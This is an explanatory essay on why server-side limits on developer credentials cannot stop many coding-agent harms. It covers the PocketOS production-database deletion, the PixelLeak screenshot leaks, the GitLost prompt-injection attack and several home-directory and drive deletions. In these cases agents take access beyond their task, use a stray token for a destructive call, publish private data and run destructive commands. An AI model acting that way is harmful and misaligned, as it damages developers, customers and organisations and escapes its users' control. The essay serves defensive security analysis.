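# Agent harms that server-side limits on developer credentials cannot stop

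## What server-side limits can and cannot refuse

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls online services to carry out a task for a software developer. The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls (open this file, run this command), applies any permission rules the developer has set, and returns the results to the model. Cursor and Claude Code are well-known coding agents. On a developer's own machine, such an agent can usually use every credential the developer can, including access tokens, cloud keys, database passwords and signed-in editor sessions.

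The companies that host databases, code and servers can limit what a credential does. They may, for instance, refuse a deletion or carry it out two days late. This is a server-side limit: the service that receives the request enforces it outside the agent's machine, so it holds even when everything on that machine has gone wrong. The protection is strong but narrow, because a service can block or delay only the requests that reach it.

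### How an agent comes to hold a developer's credentials

A coding agent can get a developer's credentials without anyone handing them over. When the harness runs a shell command, the operating system starts that command as a process under the developer's account. Unix file permissions depend on the account, as *Your coding agent has your keys* points out, so they apply in the same way to the agent's commands and the developer's own. If the developer can read a configuration file that contains a token, so can the agent.

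Credentials can also reach an agent's commands through environment variables. Developers who run Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service may store their Amazon cloud keys in the program's settings file. The security company Imperva warns in *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?* that every shell command the agent starts may then receive those keys. The keys were meant for model calls, but if their permissions are broad, they give access to the whole cloud account.

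An agent can use a credential that isn't stored on disk. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes a test in which an agent on a remote machine tried to copy a private code repository unrelated to its work. The attempt failed because Git gets the login through a connection to the developer's editor, and the editor wasn't connected. When the developer later reconnected it to debug some other code, the same copy succeeded, although the agent's configuration hadn't changed.

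Vendors sometimes recommend letting an agent use the developer's own credentials. Railway, a cloud hosting company, tells coding agents on a user's machine to work through its command-line program, using the session saved there when the developer logged in. The alternative is to keep the real credential out of the agent's reach. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts for Claude Code, a proxy gives the agent a narrower credential and replaces it with the developer's actual GitHub token in outgoing requests.

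Security engineers call this kind of power ambient authority, meaning that a program has it because of where it runs, not because someone granted it for the task at hand. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to coding agents, which inherit their operator's file, credential and network access and then read repository text and issue reports written by strangers.

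Ambient authority caused problems long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its engineers had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

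Every line of code in the story was correct when its programmer wrote it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to state which it was using for a given write. Hardy favours using capabilities, references that both name a file and carry permission to write to it. A user without access to the billing file would then have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

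A coding agent is a deputy in the same position. Hegelich and colleagues observe that its second master is whatever document or tool description it last retrieved. An attack that gets the model to follow text in such material as though it came from the user is called prompt injection. But an agent can also misuse its authority without an attacker, as happened in the best-known case of 2026.

### What the receiving service can check

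Cedar, a language for writing authorisation rules, gives a convenient general form. A policy states which principals (authenticated callers) can take which actions, on which resources, in what context. So a request can be written as

r = (caller, action, resource, context)

and a server-side limit is a rule that maps r to one of three answers: allow, refuse, or hold for later. Context covers whatever else the service knows at that moment, such as the hour, the state of the resource, or a count of earlier requests. The usual limits differ mainly in which part of r they look at.

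Scoped tokens limit what a caller can reach. Railway offers three kinds of API token: one reaches everything the user can reach, one reaches a single workspace, and one reaches a single environment (such as production or a test copy) within one project. A token counts as a separate caller, which can surprise administrators. Railway warns that when a company restricts which of its people can see a project, the workspace's tokens can still reach everything they could before.

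A deny policy blocks an action even if other rules permit it. One example policy from Cedar forbids everyone except the owner from doing anything with a private resource. The owner still needs a separate permission to use it. Similarly, a cloud administrator can forbid a role from deleting anything.

Services can limit deletion in two gentler ways. Deletion protection is a flag on a resource that makes the service refuse to delete it until somebody clears the flag. Delayed deletion accepts the request but keeps the data for a fixed period. The delay is especially useful because the service does not need to distinguish a good deletion from a bad one.

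Code hosts can protect a branch, which is a parallel line of work on the same code. They can refuse direct pushes to the main branch, refuse attempts to rewrite its history, and accept changes only after tests and review. Quotas cap total use. Railway's *Volumes* page, for example, lists default storage limits of 0.5 GB on the free plan, 5 GB on the hobby plan and 50 GB for teams. Spending limits also cap a total, but with added complications.

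A service can also hold a merge or a production release until somebody other than the requester approves it. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, whom Hegelich and colleagues quote on protection that needs "two keys to unlock it". A stolen or misused credential supplies only one of the two. For this to work, the service has to hold the request, and the approver has to use a login that is not on the developer's machine. A prompt in the harness where the same developer clicks "yes" is a different and weaker control.

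### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

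The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It searched the machine for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single volumeDelete request to Railway, which hosted the company's systems, with the identifier of the storage volume that held the production database. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

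The volume's backups appeared to have been deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

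The data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company's own account, that Railway keeps a separate set of off-site disaster backups, and that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable because the deletion cascaded to their records. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS and its customers had several bad days, but accounts that still describe the data as lost are out of date.

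Critics online told Crane that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That is a good short definition of ambient authority, but it doesn't excuse leaving a powerful token in a stray file.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, and that this one had account-wide reach because the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway's later guide partly supports both: its token types differ in reach, but it lists none that can only edit domains. A token confined to staging should have stopped the call, but one that Crane had made for the production domains might well have allowed it, since the database was also in production.

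PocketOS had also written safety rules into its project configuration, but these had no effect because they reached the model as text. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, Microsoft's guidance for Visual Studio Code, states that "Instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement." It also warns that stopping an agent does not reverse a network request it has already completed. At PocketOS, nine seconds was too little time for anyone to stop the agent.

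Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it covered only the web dashboard. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The same deletion through the API took effect at once, and the company's documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, described it as permanent. Another customer had run into this problem eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call, and a Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard. The post describes the deletion as the customer's own mistake. A safeguard that doesn't cover the API fails for both humans and agents, but agents will encounter the problem sooner because they tend to go straight to the API.

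After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, a change it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). In August, the customer alfer-svg (2026) complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that a leftover volume was still there after attempts to remove it through the API, the command-line program and the dashboard. Railway's support bot answered that the volume was inside its 48-hour window, which neither the customer nor the staff could shorten. Even a caller entitled to delete the data could not have it destroyed early. That is the protection needed against a repeat of PocketOS, provided that somebody notices the deletion within two days.

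### Four ways past the check

Suppose a company has learned from all this. One of its developers has a laptop with four things on it:

- a database login that can read the customer tables but not change them;
- a token that can push code to feature branches (side branches for work in progress) but not to the main branch;
- a cloud role that can create and modify resources, with a deny policy against deleting any;
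- a home directory of personal files, among them photographs, tax papers and some work that exists nowhere else.

A coding agent runs under the developer's account and can use all four. Suppose also that the agent cannot switch off the limits, because the credentials that administer them are kept elsewhere. This is a generous assumption. A role that can edit its own deny policy can remove its own limits.

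On this laptop, the PocketOS request fails. The cloud provider refuses if the agent tries to delete a storage volume, the database refuses if it tries to empty a customer table, and the code host refuses if it tries to overwrite the main branch. Each service can refuse without information about why the agent made the request, because the caller, action and resource are enough to identify the harm.

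Harm that is not visible there gets through, and the form of the rule shows how. The rule takes in r and nothing else.

When an agent uses a database login to read a thousand customer records while investigating a bug, the database correctly allows it. The harm depends on where the records go next, which is decided on the laptop. They could end up in a private test file or on a public web page. The database can't check this because the read request doesn't include a destination, and the database has to allow or refuse the read before there is one.

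Server-side limits cannot stop an agent from deleting files in the developer's home directory, such as photographs. The agent's process deletes them from the laptop's disk without sending a request to the server, so even the strictest deny policy is never evaluated.

Suppose a caller uses the token for feature branches to make two pushes to the same branch in the same circumstances, one with a sound repair and one with a repair that breaks the billing code unnoticed. If the rule examines only caller, action, resource and context, the two pushes are the same request r, so the rule must allow both or refuse both. A stricter rule stops the useful work along with the harmful. The service can require test results or a reviewer's approval as part of the context, which separates some bad changes from good ones, but this relies on the tests or the reviewer rather than on the permission. The cloud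 role has the same problem on a larger scale. Visual Studio Code's guidance lists changing infrastructure settings and triggering a deployment or a payment among the things an agent can do on a developer's behalf with no ill intent. Developers also ask for these actions, so a harmful request can look the same as a useful one.

Finally, the cloud role can start servers. A rule that checks each request separately will approve the hundredth server as readily as the first, because each request is harmless even when the total is harmful. Quotas exist to limit such totals, but they cover only the quantities that someone thought to limit.

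There is some experimental evidence that judging actions one by one can miss harm, though it comes from attacks rather than spending. Hegelich and colleagues built 12 attack sequences of five steps each and ran them against an idealised policy that knew the agent's task and checked every action against it, with no memory of earlier actions. The policy missed four sequences, in which the steps stayed within the task's scope. Their own system, which tracks where data came from across steps, caught all 12. The test was small and they wrote the sequences themselves, so it can't be used to estimate how often such misses happen in practice. It does show that a rule with no memory of earlier actions can fail even when it is given a perfect description of the task.

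An agent can combine the four routes. For example, it might leak a customer table by pushing a few rows at a time in what looks like ordinary test data.

The company's server-side limits apply only to requests sent to a service whose rules the company writes. GitHub applies the company's branch rules to the company's repositories, but if the agent uploads the same code to a repository in a stranger's account, the stranger's rules apply, and they presumably allow it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation cautions for a related reason that permitting a domain as broad as github.com can open a path for data to leave. The same gap exists for destructive requests, even when the harm is as clear from the request as it was at PocketOS. If the developer's home directory contains a key to a personal cloud account, the company's deny policy does not cover that account, and a request to delete everything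 in it is subject only to limits set by the developer or by the provider's defaults.

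## Leaking data that the agent is allowed to read

Exfiltration is the movement of data, by attack or by mistake, to a place where people not entitled to it can read it. It takes at least two steps, a read and a send, which usually go to different services, whereas deleting a database takes one request to one service. Exfiltration is the hardest of the four harms for a service to prevent, because the agent needs to read the data to do its work.

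Suppose the developer with the laptop asks the agent to find out why some invoices carry the wrong address. The database rightly returns the affected customers' records, and whether any harm follows depends on the source and the destination together. Write E(s) for the set of people entitled to read a source s, and R(d) for the set of people who can read a destination d. Moving data from s to d is a leak when

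R(d) ⊄ E(s)

or in words, when at least one person can read the destination who had no right to read the source. The database's permissions roughly describe E(s), but a read request contains no d. The service that later receives the records can work out R(d), but it gets only text or pixels, with nothing attached to show their origin. Each service has half of the comparison.

The safeguards against deletion don't work against leaks. A company can block its developers' credentials from deleting storage volumes with little disruption, because developers seldom need to delete them, but developers can't work without reading data. Undoing the damage isn't possible either. Railway can restore a volume for 48 hours after it is deleted, but no one can take back a file once a stranger has downloaded it.

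### What a theft needs and what an accident needs

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that an attacker can steal data through prompt injection when an agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He was writing about an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on agents that used GitHub's MCP server, a program that gives language models tools for working with GitHub. They filed an issue (a public bug report or request) in a public repository, with instructions to read the repository owner's other repositories. An agent that followed the instructions disclosed private information about its own user.

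Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft. A coding agent on a developer's machine normally meets all three, because it can read the developer's files and databases, it reads issues and web pages that strangers wrote, and it can push code or send requests to a web address.

An agent can leak data by accident if it can read private data and send it elsewhere. Nobody has to plant an instruction, because the task itself can give the agent a reason to send the data somewhere unsuitable. Even a filter that caught every hostile instruction would therefore not stop an agent from publishing customer records while carrying out a legitimate task.

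### PixelLeak

Glow's *PixelLeak*, which the security company published on 29 September 2026, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories that summer. The developers using the agents worked at over 300 organisations, including one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, where a company's security team would not normally look.

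In every case that Glow investigated, a developer had changed something visible in a program and made the routine request that the agent show reviewers the screen before and after. Reviewers read such changes in a pull request, a page on GitHub where a developer proposes code for merging. A person can drag a picture into that page in a web browser, but the agents used GitHub's command-line program, which could write only text. Pictures saved in the private repository appeared broken on the page, so the agents made a second, public repository and linked to the pictures there.

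At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a repair to an internal billing screen, and the screenshots it published showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, the published screenshots showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source program that uploads screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the agents found and used it themselves. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround within a week as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows. They used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features still weeks or months from release.

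Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory by giving Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model, a private project containing a Minesweeper game and asking it to change the colour of the header and show the result. The agent created a new public repository and put two screenshots in it. In its recorded reasoning, the agent mentioned that the project was private, but only to explain why the pictures would not display. It also cited a requirement to leave nothing in the project except the game's one page, which ruled out other places for the pictures. Real tasks may not have that requirement. This single run can't show how often agents do this, but it shows that the task is enough to cause it, without an attacker or gitshot.

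The number of exposed images is less certain than how the agents exposed them. Khandelwal (2026) points out in *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, and that it sells software meant to stop agents from doing this. Glow also has not said whether any outsider downloaded them. However, GitHub (2026) confirms the obstacle the agents faced, which was that its command-line program previously wrote only text. According to Khandelwal, the agents Glow found in real use ran on several models, so the fault was not specific to one model.

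The billing case shows how little a server could have done at each step.

| Step | Where the request went | Grounds for refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the billing screen and captures it | The company's billing system, or a copy on the laptop | None, since checking that screen was the task |
| The agent looks for a way to attach the picture to the private pull request | Nowhere, because the program had no such function | No request to refuse |
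| The agent creates a public repository in the developer's personal account | GitHub, under the developer's own settings | None under the company's rules, which do not apply there |
| The agent uploads the pictures | GitHub, under the same settings | None that a scan for text would find |
| The agent links the pictures in the private pull request | GitHub, under the company's rules | A link to outside images, but they are already public |

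The last step is the only one where the company's rules applied and the request looked odd. A company could automatically flag pull requests with images from outside its own repositories. Flagging them would come too late to stop the first leak, but it might have exposed the habit at the software vendor before it reached a thousand uploads.

To limit repository creation more strongly, large companies can use GitHub accounts that the company owns and that can't publish anything. An agent with only such an account on its machine could not have made the public repository. But many developers also have a personal login on the same laptop, and an agent can make a picture visible through any image host that accepts uploads.

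GitHub removed the original obstacle on 1 September. Its command-line program can now attach images and videos directly if the user has write access to the repository. This is a safe route rather than a limit, and it may prevent more leaks than any refusal would, because it removes the agent's reason to improvise. However, the feature doesn't work on Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run themselves. It accepts the token from an ordinary login or a "classic" access token, but GitHub doesn't list its newer, more narrowly scoped tokens, so a company that has carefully restricted its agents may find that they can't use it. Skills that agents saved in July also still contain the old instructions until somebody edits them.

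Glow's advice concerns the laptop more than the server. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's recommendation that security teams, not individual developers, should control how agents are configured.

### GitLost

GitLost, an attack that Noma Security's research group published in July 2026, shows that data can leak even when one service handles both the source and the destination. In PixelLeak, one could blame the split between services, since the company controlled the source and the destination was the developer's personal account.

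*GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an AI agent on GitHub's side when something happens in a repository. In this case, the workflow started when somebody was assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a public comment in reply. This satisfies all three of Willison's conditions, and the attacker needs no account in the organisation. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched a file from a private test repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this depended on how the model responded to the request, and Levi got past them by changing the wording.

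GitHub received both the read and the comment, so it could in principle have compared E(s) with R(d). But it checked the permissions for each request separately. The workflow was allowed to read private repositories and to comment in public, so both requests passed.

Accounts of the case disagree about who was at fault. Levi calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's settings, as its title indicates. The settings were poor, since an agent that answers strangers in public has little need to read private code, and without that access the attack would have found nothing. But GitHub's product makes it easy to let an agent both answer strangers and read private code, so GitHub can expect users to do it.

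GitHub could block the leak by refusing public comments from any run that has read a private repository, whatever instructions the model had followed from the issue. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* says that the flaw has no fix in code and that Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The claim that no fix exists is true of the model's readiness to follow instructions in the text it reads, but too pessimistic about the leak. Noma's recommendations, as listed in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), include narrower permissions and limits on what agents may disclose publicly.

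### Secrets in the agent's own output

Besides screenshots and source files, agents also leak passwords and tokens, often when nobody has asked for them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the machine's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The read did not involve a server, so no server-side rule could have stopped it.

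A coding agent's model usually runs on its vendor's computers, so any data the harness passes to the model, including secrets, leaves the laptop. The developer's company may have a contract that covers this. A secret passed to the model is also in the session's transcript, and the agent can copy it from there into a log, a test or a comment that other people may have access to.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often skills put credentials at risk in this way in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a snapshot of 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code and mock credentials, each with a unique marker so they could trace it. Every candidate ran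 three times on its normal job and three times on material with hostile instructions inserted. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had shown suspicious behaviour and compared what each one did with its stated purpose.

The study confirmed 520 leaking skills, about 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Only 83 of the skills were malicious. The other 437, or 84%, leaked through carelessness. Of the 1,371 unintentional issues, 1,007 (73.5%) came from code that printed sensitive values, typically for debugging. Printing a token on a programmer's own screen does little harm, but when an agent runs the code, the harness captures the printed text and gives it to the model. Anyone who can get the model to repeat its context can then get the token.

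Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked when it reaches any recipient or channel that the skill's stated function neither declares nor requires, so many of the leaks they count reach only the model's context and never an outsider. They also count skills rather than uses, so a careless skill that nobody installs weighs as much as a popular one. They report that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their test results, where 237 skills behaved properly until the researchers fed them hostile text. The finding that carelessness is several times as common as malice does not depend on the figure of 466.

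### Seven server-side remedies

Server-side limits can still make a leak smaller or less useful to whoever finds it. How much they help differs greatly between leaked credentials and ordinary data.

Narrower read permissions are the best place to start, and they would have stopped GitLost. On the example laptop, the company could replace the login for the customer tables with one for a test database of invented customers. PixelLeak's screenshots of billing records would then have been harmless, but its screenshots of unreleased products would still have been harmful. This remedy doesn't suit every task, because some faults appear only with real data, and to repair them the agent has to read the records the company least wants published.

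Row-level rules narrow access further. Databases such as PostgreSQL can use them to restrict a login to certain rows of a table, such as those of the customer whose invoice is wrong. A leak then exposes one customer instead of fifty thousand. However, someone has to set the restriction for each task, and fixing a fault that affects many customers requires access to many rows. The database still cannot control where the agent sends the rows it reads.

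A company can also make a credential valid only from certain networks, such as its office or its private connection. If an agent prints a database password in a public comment, a stranger can't use it from outside those networks. This protects well against the kind of exposure that Udinmwen reports, but it doesn't stop the agent's own reads, which come from the developer's laptop on the approved network.

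Cloud data perimeters come closest to comparing where data comes from with where it is going. They are organisation-wide rules that let only the company's own identities use its cloud resources, only from expected networks, and stop those identities from writing to anyone else's storage. If the agent uses the laptop's cloud role to copy a customer file into a stranger's storage, the cloud provider can refuse, because the request names both the caller and the destination. In effect, the rule treats anything a company role writes as company data, which must stay with the company. This fails when the agent downloads the file with the company's role and uploads it with a different login or to a different provider. In PixelLeak, the destination was a personal GitHub account, which no cloud perimeter covers.

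Short-lived tokens limit how long a leaked credential is useful, but they don't protect data that someone has already read with them. If a token expires after an hour, someone who finds it in a public log the next morning can't use it. If an agent used that token to read a customer's home address, though, the address is still private a year later, and publishing it would do just as much harm.

Secret scanning has a similar bias because it looks for recognisable patterns. Many credentials have one. Amazon access keys, for instance, begin with the letters AKIA. GitHub blocks pushes to public repositories that contain such patterns, even in personal accounts, so this is one of the few limits that reach beyond the company's own repositories. But customers' names and most passwords have no standard prefix. Glow also warns that scanners "read text, not pixels", so a screenshot of a settings page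 passes even if an access key is legible on it. Deleting leaked data may come too late, because other people may already have copied it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had removed from their own repositories survived in more than 50 independent forks, the copies that other people had made. The owner of a token can make every copy useless by cancelling it at the service that issued it, but there is no way to do this for a customer's medical history.

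Limits on bulk export cap how much a login can read in a given time. Suppose the customer table has 50,000 rows and the database allows the developer's login to read 1,000 a day. An agent then needs 50 days to read the whole table, which gives the company time to notice. But the cap has to be high enough for ordinary work, and the database allows any read below it. The billing screenshots would have stayed under any cap, since a screen displays only a handful of records. A cap is worth having because it makes a leak smaller, but it doesn't protect the customers whose records the agent reads within the limit.

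### Labels that travel with the data

The remedies above do not compare R(d) with E(s), except where a data perimeter approximates the comparison. Doing it properly requires following the data from the read to the send. Data-flow tracking does this by labelling data according to its origin and checking the labels before the data is sent anywhere. It has to run where both the read and the send are visible, which for a coding agent means in or around the harness.

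Here is how it would work on the example laptop, if the developer also has a personal GitHub login there.

1. The agent queries the customer table. The tracker labels the result "company staff only", because somebody at the company has given the table that label. It also marks the result as untrusted, since customers typed some of the fields and could have typed anything.
2. The agent reads a bug report on a public page. The tracker labels the text as readable by anyone, and again as untrusted.
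3. The agent writes a test file that uses both. The people entitled to read a mixture are those entitled to read every part of it, so E(x, y) = E(x) ∩ E(y), and the file is for company staff only. It is untrusted because at least one part is.
4. The agent asks to push the file to the company's private repository. Only the company's engineers can read that repository, so R(d) ⊆ E(s), and the tracker allows the push.
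5. The agent asks to upload a screenshot of the test to a public repository. Everyone can read that, so the tracker refuses, or stops and asks the developer.

The same check would have stopped GitLost. The private file is labelled for members of the organisation only, anyone can read a public comment, and nothing written in the issue changes either fact. The method is attractive mainly because its decision doesn't depend on whether an attacker has persuaded the model.

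Once customer records have entered the model's context, anything the model writes afterwards might contain them, so a strict tracker must label all of it "company staff only", even a harmless public comment that the fault is repaired. The test file keeps that label even if the agent replaces the real customers in it with invented ones, because the tracker can't distinguish the two. A tracker that never removes labels will soon block nearly everything the agent tries to publish, and developers will switch it off.

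Two designs from 2025 deal with this by keeping data away from the model that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, which divides work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies the company's policy before every tool call. On the laptop, the planning model might write a program that fetches the faulty invoices, has the second model describe what their addresses have in common, and puts the description in a private report. The planning model never receives a customer's record, so hostile text in a record can't change the plan.

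FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner work step by step, as coding agents usually do. It stores sensitive or untrusted results in variables and at first gives the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an address is missing, in a form that leaves little room for hidden instructions. The planner's context takes on a result's label only if the planner reads the full text, and its later actions then face tighter checks.

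Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging jobs with attacks built in. CaMeL completed 77% of the jobs with its guarantees in force, against 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. That drop is modest, but it would probably be larger for coding, because a programmer's next step often depends on the last error message, which a plan written in advance can't take into account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) reports a larger drop on a related problem. It adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each step also depends on what has just appeared. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

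Hegelich and colleagues built their tracking system with coding agents in mind, but their 12 attack sequences provide little evidence of how much it hinders ordinary work.

Coding agents are harder to track because they use a shell. An office assistant calls tools such as "send email", and the tracker can inspect the inputs. A coding agent can use a single command to run a script that reads a file, compresses it and uploads it. Checking only the command's text may not reveal which files the script opened. The tracker must then either follow every process at the operating-system level or treat the command as able to send anything the agent can reach, which brings back the excessive refusals. A blunter alternative is an egress allowlist, which restricts the agent to a fixed list of network addresses.

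Someone also has to supply the labels. If a company has never decided who may read its staging screenshots, the tracker has no E(s) to use for them, and the same is true of most of the data on most laptops. Developers also regularly publish things legitimately, such as open-source code, documentation and screenshots for a product launch. Each of these needs an exception to a label, and the agent must not be able to grant it.

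## Deleting and corrupting files on the developer's machine

A tracker that checks outgoing data doesn't protect files that an agent destroys on the developer's laptop. Deleting a local file involves only the laptop's operating system, so no service gets a request that it could refuse, delay or log.

Developers' machines usually hold several things that exist nowhere else:

- code that the developer has changed but not committed (saved as a version in Git), and commits not yet pushed to the code host;
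- files that Git has instructions to ignore, often large data sets and configuration files with passwords in them;
- local databases, such as a test database that took weeks to fill with useful cases;
- keys, saved logins and program settings, which the developer can usually replace, though only by hand;
- personal files, for which there may be no replacement at all.

### Three deletions

In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. Willison (2025) quotes the command that it ran:

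`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The program rm deletes files. With the flags r and f, it deletes folders and everything in them without confirmation. Everything after the flags is a target. The first three targets are project folders, and the fourth, a tilde and a slash, is Unix shorthand for the user's home directory. According to the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, that directory contained the desktop, the documents, the keychain where a Mac stores passwords, and Claude Code's login.

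To guard against this mistake, Claude Code now asks for confirmation before removing the home directory or the root of the disk, even if the user has switched off all other prompts. Anthropic describes this as a circuit breaker against model error. Permission rules written in advance cannot approve such a removal, but users who run without prompts can turn off this prompt too.

The safeguard would probably catch the December command, because the dangerous path appears in its text. It has less information when a script works out the path as it runs. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clear up temporary files left by other agents. While testing whether the script was safe, Claude deleted 700 GB of his data, including a week's work. *Tom's Hardware's Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes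 the deletion to a collision between variables, so the command's text may not have shown which folder it would delete.

The second deletion erased a whole drive. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), Google's coding tool Antigravity was trying to clear a project's cache on 27 November 2025 when it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. This Windows command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and the folder in this case was the top level of the D drive. The user, a Greek photographer called Tassos M, had wanted a program to sort pictures by rating.

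Clearing a cache is safe only if the command targets the right path, since a program can rebuild its cache. Here the tool seems to have mishandled the quotation marks that Windows commands need around any path containing a space. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a Cursor user described a similar loss and also blamed incorrect quoting.

Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and that attempts to recover the files failed. Most of the files survived only because Tassos had copies on another drive.

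In the third case, from September 2026, the agent deleted the wrong files even though it had the right folder. A developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

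The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. A program that deletes a folder tree deletes the files in the folder, then does the same in each subfolder. When it reaches a junction, it should remove the link without deleting anything in the folder it leads to. The agent's script left the junctions in place and deleted the files it reached through them.

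The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second, according to its log. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that 7,332 of the files belonged to the old mirror and that the developer counts the other 48,218 as live. The agent noticed the mistake only after the script had finished. At that speed, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop the script. A check for dangerous paths would probably have allowed the command, since the mirror was the folder the agent was supposed to delete.

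All three accounts come from the people who lost the files. Google confirmed only that it knew of Tassos's report and was investigating. The junction case rests on a Reddit post that no longer exists, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, and Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost. In the first two cases the explanation also came from the model, whose accounts of its own mistakes are unreliable. The commands are better evidence, so the mechanisms are more credible than the reported numbers. Anyone who knows Unix can confirm that the December command deletes a home directory, and following a link during a deletion is an old programming error.

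### Why the usual undo fails

Commands such as rm and rmdir delete files without moving them to the bin. They remove the file's entry from the disk's index and mark its space as free. On older disks, the contents often stayed there until something else overwrote them, so recovery programs had a fair chance of retrieving them. A solid-state drive receives a message called TRIM, which lists the blocks that no longer hold files, and can then erase those blocks. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, cites TRIM as an obstacle to recovery in the December case. The CyberSec Guru, a security site, describes another loss in which recovery tools could still list the files' names but found only zeros where the contents had been.

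The undo features built into coding agents cover too little. Claude Code saves checkpoints that the user can return to, but these record changes made with the agent's built-in editing tool, not changes made by shell commands, which caused all three deletions above.

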